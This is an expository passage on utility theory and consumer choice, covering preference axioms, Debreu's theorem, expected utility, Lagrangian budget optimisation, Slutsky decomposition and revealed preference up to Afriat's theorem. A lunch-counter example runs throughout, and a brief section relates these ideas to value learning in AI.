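# Utility theory, the rational consumer and the modelling of human preferences for AI

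## What does it mean to have a utility function?

Utility theory is the part of economics that describes what people want and predicts what they will choose. Its central concept is the utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person ranks higher. Economists developed the theory to explain how consumers spend their money. AI developers have since adopted much of it to estimate what people want a machine to do from the choices they make.

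A lunch counter sells three set meals at the same price. Meal A is one cup of cold-brew coffee and twelve pieces of sushi, meal B is two cups and eight pieces, and meal C is one cup and eight pieces. Meals A and B come from the MIT economist David Autor's lecture slides (Autor (2025), *Consumer preference and the theory of choice*), in which the consumer finds them equally good. If a customer orders A, economists explain her choice by a ranking of the whole menu in which A and B are tied and both are better than C. An observer who knew this ranking could also predict that she would take B if the kitchen ran out of A, and that she would not choose C while either of the others was left.

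### Four axioms

Economists write such a ranking as a *preference relation*, x ≽ y, read as "x is at least as good as y". If y ≽ x also holds, the person is indifferent between the two (x ∼ y); if not, she strictly prefers x (x ≻ y). Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare the relation to a person's answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives, she says whether she prefers one, prefers the other or regards them as equally desirable, but not how strongly she feels. She can also have preferences about choices she will never face, such as between paintings in a museum she will never visit.

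*Completeness* means that for every pair of options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This inability to compare differs from indifference. A customer who is indifferent between A and B will choose A if it gains a thirteenth piece of sushi. But when a person cannot compare two options, as the economist Mandler notes in *Economics without Preferences*, improving one of them need not make it the better one. Someone who cannot choose between losing the pyramids and losing the panda would probably still be unable to choose if one of the smaller pyramids were spared.

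*Transitivity* means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A well-known counterexample uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step and still much prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Cycles of strict preference look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. This "money pump" argument goes back to Frank Ramsey. It works only if she keeps paying regardless of the trades she has already made. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, also object to textbooks that use it to justify transitivity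 as a description of behaviour, because at best it gives people a reason to avoid cycles.

*Continuity* concerns bundles, which are lists of quantities of goods. If x ≻ y, then every bundle close enough to x must also be better than every bundle close enough to y. A customer who always prefers the meal with more coffee, and compares the sushi only when the amounts of coffee are equal, violates continuity. She prefers one cup with two pieces of sushi to one cup with none, but removing any coffee from the first meal, however little, reverses her preference. Economists call her preferences *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

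The last axiom, *non-satiation*, is that more of one good with no less of any other is always better. Someone whose ideal lunch is two cups and eight pieces violates it, because a third cup makes her lunch worse. She still has a utility function, such as minus the distance between a meal and her ideal one. Autor therefore treats non-satiation as an extra assumption, which economists add to fit observed behaviour and simplify the mathematics. It matters most when the consumer has a budget, because it ensures that she spends all of it.

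### Debreu's theorem

A function u *represents* a ranking if x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). On a finite menu, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on until every option has a number. Meal C gets 1, and A and B get 2.

When quantities vary smoothly, there are infinitely many bundles, so this procedure never finishes. For that case, the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles has a continuous utility function. Conversely, as *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) sets out, any ranking that a continuous function represents must itself be continuous.

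The general proof is hard, but with non-satiation there is a simple construction. We compare any bundle x with bundles that contain equal amounts of both goods, starting from zero and increasing. The early ones are worse than x and the later ones are better. Because the ranking is continuous, some bundle in between is exactly as good as x, and the amount of each good in that bundle serves as the utility of x. Suppose the lunch customer always values one cup of coffee the same as four pieces of sushi. Then A and B are each as good as 3.2 cups with 3.2 pieces, so both have utility 3.2. C is as good as 2.4 of each, so its utility is 2.4.

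No utility function, continuous or not, can represent lexicographic preferences over continuous quantities. Debreu showed this in a footnote to the 1954 paper. Suppose a function u did represent the coffee-first ranking. For every quantity of coffee between zero and one cup, the customer prefers that quantity with a piece of sushi to the same quantity without, so there is a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different quantities of coffee cannot overlap, because she prefers any extra coffee to any amount of sushi. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each quantity of coffee could be matched with a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers between zero and one than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

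A utility function can represent the same kind of preference on a finite set. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a filmgoer choosing a seat in a cinema with forty rows of fifty seats. She wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The function 50 × row − column + 1 represents her ranking. The weight of 50 is just large enough that no position within a row can make up for sitting one row further forward. With a thousand seats to a row, the weight would have to be about a thousand, and with a continuum of positions, no finite weight is large enough.

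### Indifference curves and ordinal utility

All the bundles that a person likes exactly as much as a given bundle form an *indifference curve*, like a contour line joining points of equal height on a map. Meals A and B lie on the same curve. The curve's slope is the rate at which she will give up one good for the other, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. In this example, the rate is four pieces of sushi for a cup of coffee. For most people the rate changes along the curve, since someone who already has plenty of coffee will give up less sushi for another cup. No trade between the two goods leaves the coffee-first customer indifferent, so each of her indifference curves is a single point.

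Two indifference curves cannot cross. If they did, the consumer would be indifferent between the bundle at the crossing and every other bundle on either curve. By transitivity, she would then be indifferent between any bundle on one curve and any bundle on the other. But away from the crossing, one curve lies above the other, so some bundle on the upper curve contains more of both goods than some bundle on the lower one. By non-satiation, she strictly prefers the bundle with more of both, which contradicts her indifference.

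Only the order of the numbers on these curves has meaning. The formula 4 × cups + pieces gives the three meals 16, 16 and 12. Dividing by five gives the 3.2, 3.2 and 2.4 of the earlier construction, and squaring the original numbers gives 256, 256 and 144. All three scales put A and B level and above C. In general, if u represents a ranking, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, and economists call a utility function that can be transformed in this way *ordinal*. The gap between A and C is 4 on one scale and 112 on another, so its size means nothing. The rate of exchange between goods, however, stays the same. Autor shows this for the common textbook function xᵅyᵝ and its logarithm, α ln x + β ln y. Along an indifference curve both have the slope αy/βx (ignoring the minus sign), because the transformation multiplies the extra utility from each good by the same factor, which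 cancels out of the ratio. Both functions describe the same person, and an observer could not tell which is "really" hers from her choices among options with certain outcomes.

### Lotteries and cardinal utility

An observer can learn more from choices that involve risk. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability attached to each. They needed one further axiom, *independence*. If one prize in a lottery is replaced with something the person likes better, and nothing else changes, she must prefer the new lottery. A pessimist who judges every lottery by its worst possible prize breaks this axiom. She is indifferent between a certain bad prize and a lottery with a 60% chance of a good prize and a 40% chance of the bad one. The economist Maurice Allais found, in experiments published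 in 1953, that less extreme people break it too.

If someone satisfies the axioms, an economist can construct their utility function by assigning 1 to the best prize and 0 to the worst. By the lottery version of continuity, every prize in between is exactly as good to that person as some ticket that pays the best prize with probability v and the worst otherwise, and v becomes the prize's utility. Independence then allows the economist to replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent ticket. The lottery is then equivalent to a single chance of the best prize, equal to the sum of each prize's probability times its utility. This sum is the lottery's *expected utility*, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

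Say the lunch customer is indifferent between meal C for certain and a ticket with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of no lunch. If we set the utility of A at 1 and of no lunch at 0, then C has utility 0.8. The step from no lunch to C is four times as large as the step from C to A, and this time the ratio is meaningful. Squaring the numbers would lower C to 0.64 and leave the ticket at 0.8, which would wrongly predict that she prefers the ticket. The only changes to the numbers that preserve her preferences are multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Utility of this kind is *cardinal*. It measures how much better one option is than another by the risks a person would run to get it, which need not match the strength of her feelings. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary for each person, it gives no basis for adding one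 person's utility to another's.

### From pleasure to ranking

Utility originally meant something more tangible. For Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, it was a quantity of pleasure and pain that one could in principle calculate. Jevons, one of the economists who put utility at the centre of economics in the 1870s, adopted Bentham's view that a pleasure's size depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. He did so in *The Theory of Political Economy*, whose preface traces the value of goods to "indefinitely small amounts of pleasure and pain". On this view, people prefer one thing to another because it gives them more utility.

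Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should confine themselves to rankings, because nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Hicks and Allen (1934) argued in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* that an economist can construct a scale of preferences from observed conduct but cannot derive a unique utility function from it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Most economists did not go that far. Blume and Easley observe that economists speak approvingly of rationality as mere consistency of choice, but in practice explain markets by what people believe and desire.

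Moscati's *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* traces the cardinal concept to a debate that Pareto himself started, about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another. This contradicts the many histories in which cardinal utility came first and ordinal utility replaced it. When utility meant pleasure, economists could explain why any two options should be comparable, since each would yield some amount of pleasure. Mandler argues that since abandoning that psychology, economists have had no explanation of why a rational person should be able to rank every pair.

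### Why AI developers need one

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence, instead of telling it in full. The evidence may be purchases, ratings, corrections or choices between two answers. A developer cannot list everything an assistant might write or do, let alone ask people to rank it all. But a utility function, or something close to one, can be fitted to a limited number of comparisons and used to assign numbers to options that nobody has compared. A training procedure can then steer the system towards options with higher numbers. Continuity allows the developer to assume that similar options deserve similar numbers. If the system has to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely serious harm, the numbers must also be cardinal.

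People need not have a utility function in their heads for any of this to hold. Autor tells students to read the existence theorem as an "as if" statement, and developers can do the same. The axioms still matter, because a person whose ranking breaks them may have no such function for the system to find. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the score is normally a single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) examines what happens without continuity, starting from a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If a ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and independent but not continuous, expected utility can still represent it, but each utility is a list of numbers, and later entries count only when the earlier ones tie. Someone who would never accept any added risk of injury for convenience has a ranking like this. A developer who fits a single-number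 utility to her choices assumes that she would accept a small enough risk of injury in exchange for the convenience.

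## How does a rational consumer spend a limited budget?

A utility function ranks every bundle of goods, including ones nobody could pay for. To predict what a person will buy, economists add prices and an income, and assume she picks the highest-ranked bundle she can afford.

Suppose the lunch customer now buys coffee and sushi separately. Coffee costs $2 a cup, sushi costs $5 a box, and she has $100 a month for both. If x is the number of cups she buys in a month and y the number of boxes, her utility function is

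u(x, y) = 0.4 ln x + 0.6 ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate at which she will exchange sushi for coffee is no longer constant. Her problem is to make u(x, y) as large as possible while spending no more than $100. For any two prices pₓ and pᵧ and any income m, the problem is to maximise u(x, y) subject to pₓx + pᵧy = m.

### The budget set

The *budget set* contains all the bundles she can afford, which are all non-negative x and y with 2x + 5y ≤ 100. On a graph it is a triangle whose corners are buying nothing, 50 cups alone and 20 boxes alone. Its sloping side is the budget line, where bundles cost exactly $100. Along this line, she gives up 0.4 of a box for every extra cup. If both prices and her income doubled, the triangle would stay the same, and so would her purchases.

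Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, set out the assumptions behind this model. Every unit of a good costs the same, so there are no quantity discounts. The consumer does not haggle or search for a better price. She knows what she is buying, unlike someone trying a restaurant for the first time. She can also buy any fraction of a unit, an assumption that matters little here because x and y can be averages over many months.

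A best bundle exists if utility is continuous and both prices are above zero. If coffee were free, a customer who always wanted more of it would never reach a best bundle. Under non-satiation, the best bundle lies on the budget line, because a customer with money left over could buy a little more of something. There is only one best bundle if her preferences are *strictly convex*, meaning that she prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. If two bundles tied for best, she could afford their average and would prefer it.

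### The Lagrangian

The method economists use to find the best bundle comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It combines the utility function and the budget in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L = 0.4 ln x + 0.6 ln y + λ(100 − 2x − 5y)

The term in brackets is the money she has not spent. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ (lambda) is the value of each unspent dollar in units of utility. The hard limit on spending is thus replaced by a loss of λ units of utility for every dollar she spends. If λ is 0.02, she chooses 10 cups and 6 boxes, which cost only $50, and if λ is 0.005, she chooses 40 cups and 24 boxes, which cost $200. The right λ is the one at which she chooses to spend exactly $100.

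To find it, we use the fact that a smooth hill is level at its top. The slope of L must be zero in every direction, which gives three *first-order conditions*:

- for coffee, 0.4/x − 2λ = 0
- for sushi, 0.6/y − 5λ = 0
- for the multiplier, 100 − 2x − 5y = 0

The coffee condition gives her spending on coffee, 2x = 0.4/λ, and the sushi condition gives her spending on sushi, 5y = 0.6/λ. These add up to 1/λ, which must equal her $100 budget, so λ = 0.01. She spends $40 on 20 cups of coffee and $60 on 12 boxes of sushi, and her utility is about 2.689.

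### Equal value per dollar

The *marginal utility* of a good is the extra utility from a little more of it, per unit. If uₓ and uᵧ are the marginal utilities of the two goods, the first-order conditions for any smooth utility function are uₓ = λpₓ and uᵧ = λpᵧ. Dividing by the prices gives

uₓ/pₓ = uᵧ/pᵧ = λ

At the best bundle, the last dollar spent on coffee adds as much utility as the last dollar spent on sushi. Suppose she bought 10 cups and 16 boxes instead, which also cost $100. One more dollar of coffee would add about 0.02 to her utility, and one less dollar of sushi would take away only about 0.0075. She would keep gaining by moving money from sushi to coffee until the two figures were equal, which happens at 20 cups and 12 boxes, where both are 0.01.

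The same condition explains why her indifference curve touches the budget line at the best bundle. Her marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which she is willing to give up sushi for coffee, equals the ratio of the marginal utilities, which is 2y/3x for this customer. With 10 cups and 16 boxes, she would give up 1.07 boxes for another cup, but at these prices she has to give up only 0.4 of a box. Her indifference curve is steeper than the budget line there and cuts through it, so some affordable bundles lie above the curve and are better. At 20 cups and 12 boxes, her marginal rate of substitution is 0.4, so the curve only touches the line and no affordable bundle lies above the curve.

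The argument requires only that the more coffee she drinks, the less sushi she will give up for another cup. Textbooks often explain this by saying that each extra cup gives less pleasure than the one before, but that assumption is unnecessary. The function x²y³ ranks bundles in the same way as this customer's utility function, and with it the marginal utility of coffee rises with every cup.

Economists call the equality *Gossen's second law*, after Hermann Heinrich Gossen, who published it in 1854. He first applied it to time. In the translation given in HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, a person without enough time for every pleasure should enjoy each in part and stop each at the same intensity. Gossen then added money and prices, and concluded that the last unit of money spent on each pleasure must yield the same enjoyment. Hardly anyone read the book, and he ordered the remaining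 copies destroyed shortly before he died. In 1878 a philosophy professor found a copy in the British Museum and told Jevons, who acknowledged that Gossen had anticipated him.

Calling Gossen's second law a "law" is misleading. *A Tale of Two Destinies* (Tubaro, 2014) reports that the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wrote the introduction to the English edition of Gossen's book, objected to the label because the result is a theorem. It follows from maximisation, so it needs no separate evidence. Gossen's first law, that a pleasure weakens the longer it continues, is a postulate about psychology and could be false.

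### The value of one more dollar

The multiplier is also the rate at which her highest attainable utility rises with her income, called the *marginal utility of income* or the *shadow price* of the budget. If her budget rises from $100 to $101, she buys 20.2 cups and 12.12 boxes, and her utility rises by 0.00995, very close to the multiplier of 0.01. The two differ because the multiplier is the rate at $100, and it falls slightly as she gets richer.

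An extra dollar raises her utility by almost the same amount however she spends it, by 0.00988 if it all goes on coffee and by 0.00992 if it all goes on sushi. Since the last dollar adds the same utility in either use, we can calculate the value of a little more income without working out how she will rearrange her purchases. This is an instance of the *envelope theorem*. Autor stresses in *Utility Maximization* that it holds only if she starts from the best bundle. If she started with 10 cups and 16 boxes instead, an extra dollar would add more than twice as much utility when spent on coffee as when spent on sushi.

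The multiplier of 0.01 depends on how we write down her preferences. The function x^0.4 y^0.6, whose logarithm is her original utility function, represents them equally well, and its first-order conditions again give 20 cups and 12 boxes. Her utility is now 14.72, however, and the multiplier is about 0.147. An extra dollar adds almost fifteen times as much utility as before, although her preferences haven't changed. Levin and Milgrom show that the multiplier can even be zero. If we subtract her maximum utility, about 2.689, from her original utility function and cube the result, the ranking of bundles stays the same, but the new function has zero slope at the best bundle, so the multiplier there is zero.

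The size of the multiplier therefore has no meaning when utility is ordinal. Levin and Milgrom point out that nothing in consumer theory supports using the multiplier to guide redistribution. Utilitarians once hoped that the marginal utility of income could serve this purpose by showing who would gain most from an extra dollar.

### When the price of coffee doubles

If we solve the problem again with letters in place of the prices and income, we get

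x = 0.4m/pₓ and y = 0.6m/pᵧ

These are her *demand functions*, which give the quantity of each good she buys at any prices and income. She always spends 40% of her budget on coffee and 60% on sushi. Fixed shares are a special feature of what economists call Cobb–Douglas utility functions. They make the arithmetic easy, but few people divide their spending so consistently.

Suppose the price of coffee rises from $2 to $4 a cup. She now buys 10 cups instead of 20, and still buys 12 boxes of sushi. The price rise has made coffee more expensive compared with sushi, and has also reduced how much her $100 can buy.

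To separate these effects, economists use *expenditure minimisation*, which finds the least money she needs to reach a given level of utility, rather than the most utility she can get for $100. At the old prices, the cheapest way to reach a utility of 2.689 is to buy 20 cups and 12 boxes for $100. At the new prices that bundle costs $140, but she can reach the same utility for as little as $131.95 by replacing some of the coffee with sushi, buying about 13.2 cups and 15.8 boxes.

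| Situation | Money | Cups | Boxes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee at $2 | $100 | 20 | 12 | 2.69 |
| Coffee at $4, with compensation | $131.95 | 13.2 | 15.8 | 2.69 |
| Coffee at $4, without compensation | $100 | 10 | 12 | 2.41 |

The fall from 20 cups to 13.2 is the *substitution effect*. She is no worse off, but she drinks less coffee because sushi is now cheaper relative to coffee. The fall from 13.2 to 10 is the *income effect* of taking the compensation away. Her sushi purchases do not change because the substitution effect adds 3.8 boxes and the income effect removes the same number.

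For small price changes, the *Slutsky equation*, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, expresses the same split:

∂x/∂pₓ = ∂h/∂pₓ − x · ∂x/∂m

Here h is the amount of coffee in the cheapest bundle that keeps her utility constant, often called Hicksian demand after John Hicks. The term on the left is the total effect of the price change, the next is the substitution effect and the last is the income effect. Suppose the price of coffee rises from $2 to $2.01. She buys 20 cups, so this is like making her 20 cents poorer, which is how Wolitzky explains the income term in *Consumer Theory*. She buys 0.2 fewer cups for each dollar of income she loses, so the income effect reduces her purchases by 0.04 cups. The substitution effect reduces them by another 0.06 cups, for a total of about 0.1 cups.

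When a good's price rises, the substitution effect can never increase the amount bought, but the income effect can increase or reduce it. Coffee is a *normal* good for this customer, because she buys less of it when she is poorer. People buy more of an *inferior* good when they are poorer, as some do with instant noodles. If the income effect outweighs the substitution effect for an inferior good, a price rise makes people buy more of it, and economists call it a *Giffen good*.

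Maximisation also implies a symmetry between the effects of the two prices. If we keep her utility constant, a rise in the price of sushi increases her coffee purchases at a rate of 2.4 cups per dollar, and a rise in the price of coffee increases her sushi purchases at the same rate, 2.4 boxes per dollar. The two rates are equal for any pair of goods and any consumer who maximises a smooth utility function, so economists can test the theory by measuring them. Levin and Milgrom report that many economists once saw this symmetry as a triumph of formal methods. Critics replied that formal research has produced few results like it, and that the assumption of maximisation does badly in some laboratory experiments.

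Expenditure minimisation also lets us measure harm without relying on the units of utility. After the price rise, the customer would need an extra $31.95 to be as well off as before, which is called the *compensating variation*. Losing $24.21 at the old prices would have hurt her as much as the price rise did, and this is the *equivalent variation*. The amounts differ because the first restores her old level of utility and the second matches her new one, but neither changes if we square or cube her utility function. Adding such amounts across people is harder to justify because it treats a dollar lost by a poor person as equal to a dollar lost by a rich one, which Levin and Milgrom call the most problematic part of using these measures.

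### Buying none of a good

The customer in this example will always buy some of both goods, because the logarithm of either quantity falls without limit as that quantity approaches zero. But real shoppers buy none of most products. Oregon State University's *Consumer Choice* gives the example of someone who likes Coke and Pepsi equally. If Coke costs $1 and Pepsi $1.50, she has no reason to buy any Pepsi.

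Suppose a second customer has the utility function u = x + y, so a cup and a box are always equally good to her. She would always give up a whole box for a cup, but at the same prices of $2 and $5, she has to give up only 0.4 of a box. No bundle makes these two rates equal. Her best bundle is a *corner solution*, at the end of the budget line where she buys only cups.

The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions* extend Lagrange's method to such cases by giving a multiplier to every constraint, including the rule that quantities cannot be negative. The Lagrangian becomes

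L = x + y + λ(100 − 2x − 5y) + μₓx + μᵧy

and its first-order conditions are 1 − 2λ + μₓ = 0 and 1 − 5λ + μᵧ = 0. None of the multipliers may be negative. There is also a rule called *complementary slackness*: if a constraint has room to spare, its multiplier must be zero. If she buys some coffee, for example, then μₓ = 0.

We can now try each possibility in turn:

- If she buys both goods, μₓ and μᵧ are both zero. Then λ must be 0.5 according to the coffee condition and 0.2 according to the sushi condition, which is impossible.
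- If she buys only sushi, λ = 0.2 and μₓ = −0.6. A negative multiplier is not allowed, and here it means that she would gain by buying some coffee.
- If she buys only coffee, λ = 0.5 and μᵧ = 1.5. All the conditions hold, so she buys 50 cups.

The 1.5 is the utility she would lose if she had to buy a box of sushi, because she would give up 2.5 cups of coffee to pay for it and gain only one unit of utility. Gossen's law therefore applies only to the goods that a person buys. A good she does not buy can give her less utility per dollar, as sushi does here, with 0.2 against 0.5 for coffee. An observer can work out from the first customer's purchases the exact rate at which she would exchange a little sushi for coffee, but can learn from the second customer's only that a cup is worth at least 0.4 of a box to her. She would make the same purchases if sushi cost $3.

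Complementary slackness also covers a person who can buy everything she wants without spending her whole budget. If her ideal lunches cost $80 a month and she has $100, she leaves $20 unspent, and λ is zero because more income would not increase her utility.

### When the method fails

Autor, Cohen and colleagues remind their students that a point which satisfies a first-order condition may be a minimum. In an example from Autor's slides, a customer likes coffee and likes sushi, but dislikes having them together. If her utility is x² + y² for x cups of coffee and y boxes of sushi, the first-order conditions from Lagrange's method give 6.9 cups and 17.2 boxes, which is the worst bundle on her budget line. Her utility there is about 345, compared with 400 if she spends everything on sushi and 2,500 if she spends everything on coffee.

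Her preferences are not convex, since she likes extremes better than mixtures. A bundle that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions is guaranteed to be a best one if preferences are convex and some mild technical assumptions hold. Without convexity, the bundles that satisfy these conditions are only candidates, and we still have to compare them to find the best.

The method also needs smooth indifference curves. A customer who wants exactly one cup with each box, and has no use for extra amounts of either, has indifference curves with a right-angled kink. The marginal rate of substitution is undefined at the kink, so it can't be set equal to the price ratio. Her problem is still easy to solve without calculus. A cup and a box together cost $7, so she buys about 14.3 of each.

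Indivisible goods cause more trouble. If the shop sells only whole cups and whole boxes, the first customer still buys 20 cups and 12 boxes with $100. With $101, her best choice is 18 cups and 13 boxes, so the extra dollar makes her drink less coffee. Her utility rises by about 0.006 instead of the 0.01 that the multiplier predicts, because the multiplier is a derivative and describes small adjustments, which she can't make when she has to buy whole units.

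A consumer choosing between two goods can check every affordable bundle, but with hundreds of goods there are far too many to check. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, prove that the problem with indivisible goods is *NP-complete*: it is easy to check whether a proposed bundle reaches a given level of utility, but nobody knows a method of finding such a bundle that is fast in every case. In one version of the problem, a shopper must find a set of gadgets within her budget that together can make calls, send email, play music and so on.

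They illustrate the difficulty with John, who spends a little over $3 every morning on a coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but believes he cannot afford a car. His friend Mary, who has just bought one for $99 a month, points out that he could do the same if he gave up his morning treat. John buys the car. Mary has drawn his attention to a bundle that was already in his budget set, without telling him anything new about cars, prices or his own tastes.

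Gilboa and his co-authors conclude that even the best software could not reliably prevent such oversights. That claim is stronger than their theorem, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many everyday budgets may be much easier. The result also depends on how the problem is written down. With a complete table of the utility of every affordable bundle, finding the largest number would be simple, although the table could be enormous. The standard model assumes that a consumer considers every bundle she can afford, but people like John plainly do not, whether or not the problem is hard for a computer.

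Georgescu-Roegen had made a related complaint decades earlier. In an analogy Tubaro quotes, he compared the consumer of standard theory to a bird that surveys the ground from above and dives at the best spot. He thought real people were more like worms, which choose a direction from wherever they are and crawl along it. If preferences are convex and goods are divisible, a worm that keeps moving to better bundles can still reach the best one. Otherwise it can get stuck, as John did, at a bundle that no small change would improve.

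### Time and attention as budgets

Both time and money limit what people consume, and Gossen saw time as the basic scarcity. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, and someone who could have worked that evening also gives up the wages. Since people can turn time into money by working more, Becker (1965) replaced the separate budgets for time and money with a single one in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*. The *full price* of an activity is the money it costs plus the value of the time it takes. A person's *full income* is what she would have if she spent all her available time earning.

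Suppose a cup of coffee takes the lunch customer six minutes and a box of sushi takes half an hour. Besides her $100, she has seven and a half hours a month for lunch, and could work during any of them for $20 an hour. The full price of a cup is then $4, the full price of a box is $15, and her full income is $250. She still spends 40% of it on coffee and 60% on sushi, which now buys 25 cups and 10 boxes. If her wage rose to $40, the full prices would be $6 and $25, and sushi would become more expensive relative to coffee because it takes more time per dollar of its price.

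The weights on coffee and sushi in her utility function are 0.4 and 0.6, but an observer who knew only the shop prices would conclude that they are equal, because she pays $50 for coffee and $50 for sushi. The observer could not detect this mistake from her receipts.

If she cannot work during those hours, the two budgets stay separate and each has its own multiplier. Her best bundle is still 25 cups and 10 boxes. An extra dollar is worth 0.004 units of utility and an extra hour 0.08, so she would pay up to $20 an hour for a little more time. Rewriting her utility function without changing her preferences multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so only their ratio is meaningful.

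In his Nobel lecture, Becker added imperfect memory and a limited capacity for calculation to the list of constraints, though he still considered limited time the most fundamental. One can also treat attention as a budget. A shopper with an hour to compare products would divide it so that the last minute spent on each comparison was equally useful. But unlike money, attention is used up in deciding how to allocate it. A shopper who takes this into account will stop looking before she has considered every bundle, and may miss the best one.

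Gilboa and colleagues suggest that households deal with this by copying one another's purchases and by *mental accounting*, which means setting separate limits for categories such as food, clothing and travel. Each category is then a problem small enough to solve. The drawback is that a dollar may be worth more in one account than in another. If John had separate accounts for breakfast and transport, he could have spent each one perfectly and still never have thought of giving up coffee to afford a car.

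## Can preferences be worked out from purchases?

The previous section used a utility function to work out what a consumer would buy. An observer usually has to do the reverse and infer the utility function from purchases, because only the purchases are visible.

In 1938 Samuelson proposed starting from purchases and defining preference by choice alone. Economists at the time assumed that indifference curves bend in a particular way, and Samuelson saw no reason to believe this except that it led to plausible predictions about demand. Under his alternative, a person who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another *reveals* that she ranks the first at least as high as the second. Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that many economists are wrong to remember the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to abolish utility, since he was advocating ordinal utility from about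 the middle of 1938.

### Two lunches

On Monday coffee costs $1 a cup and sushi costs $2 a roll, and a customer buys one cup and two rolls. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two cups and one roll. She spends $5 each time.

On Monday, Tuesday's lunch would have cost her only $4. She could have bought it and spent the remaining dollar on more food, which under non-satiation she would have preferred to Tuesday's lunch alone. Since she chose Monday's lunch instead, she must strictly prefer it to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, Monday's lunch would also have cost $4, so by the same argument she strictly prefers Tuesday's. No utility function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give each lunch a higher number than the other.

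Her purchases violate Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), which requires that a person who reveals a preference for one bundle over another never reveals the opposite preference.

Her colleague faces the same prices and also spends $5 a day. He buys three cups and one roll on Monday, and two cups and one roll on Tuesday. On Monday he could have had Tuesday's lunch for $4, so he prefers Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's lunch would have cost $7, which he could not afford, so he reveals nothing by not buying it. His purchases therefore pass the test.

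The argument depends on assuming non-satiation. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without an assumption of this kind, every set of purchases is consistent with utility maximisation, because a person who was indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything.

### Longer cycles

Comparing purchases in pairs can miss an inconsistency. Suppose someone buys one drink a day for $2:

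| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Coffee |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Tea |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Juice |

No two days contradict each other, but together they reveal that she prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, the same kind of cycle that cost the stamp collector thirty cents. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, or SARP, which rules out cycles of any length. It differs from the weak axiom only when there are three or more goods, because with two, purchases that contain a longer cycle always violate the weak axiom as well.

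The strong axiom is a little too strict. If coffee and tea both cost $2 and a person buys coffee one day and tea the next, she reveals that each is at least as good as the other. The strong axiom treats this as a violation, but she may be indifferent. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, allows such ties. It forbids only cycles with at least one strict step, where the bundle she passed over was cheaper than the one she bought.

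A computer can quickly check whether a set of purchases satisfies GARP. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so a hundred purchases take on the order of a million steps. Checking whether a shopper's choices are consistent can therefore be much easier than finding the best bundle within a budget, which Gilboa and colleagues proved to be NP-complete when goods are indivisible.

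### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what a person would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat took up the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). He proved that if the list passes GARP, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase on it a best affordable choice. If the list fails, no utility function that satisfies non-satiation fits it. A utility function is *concave* if the utility of any mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.

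To build the function, we look for a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that every pair of purchases s and t satisfies the *Afriat inequalities*:

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the bundle bought at prices pₜ, and pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost at those prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain that λₜ is the Lagrange multiplier from the consumer's problem, the utility of one more dollar. A smooth concave utility function never rises above its tangent, and at a best bundle the tangent's slopes are λₜ times the prices. So moving from bundle t to bundle s adds at most λₜ units of utility for each extra dollar s would have cost.

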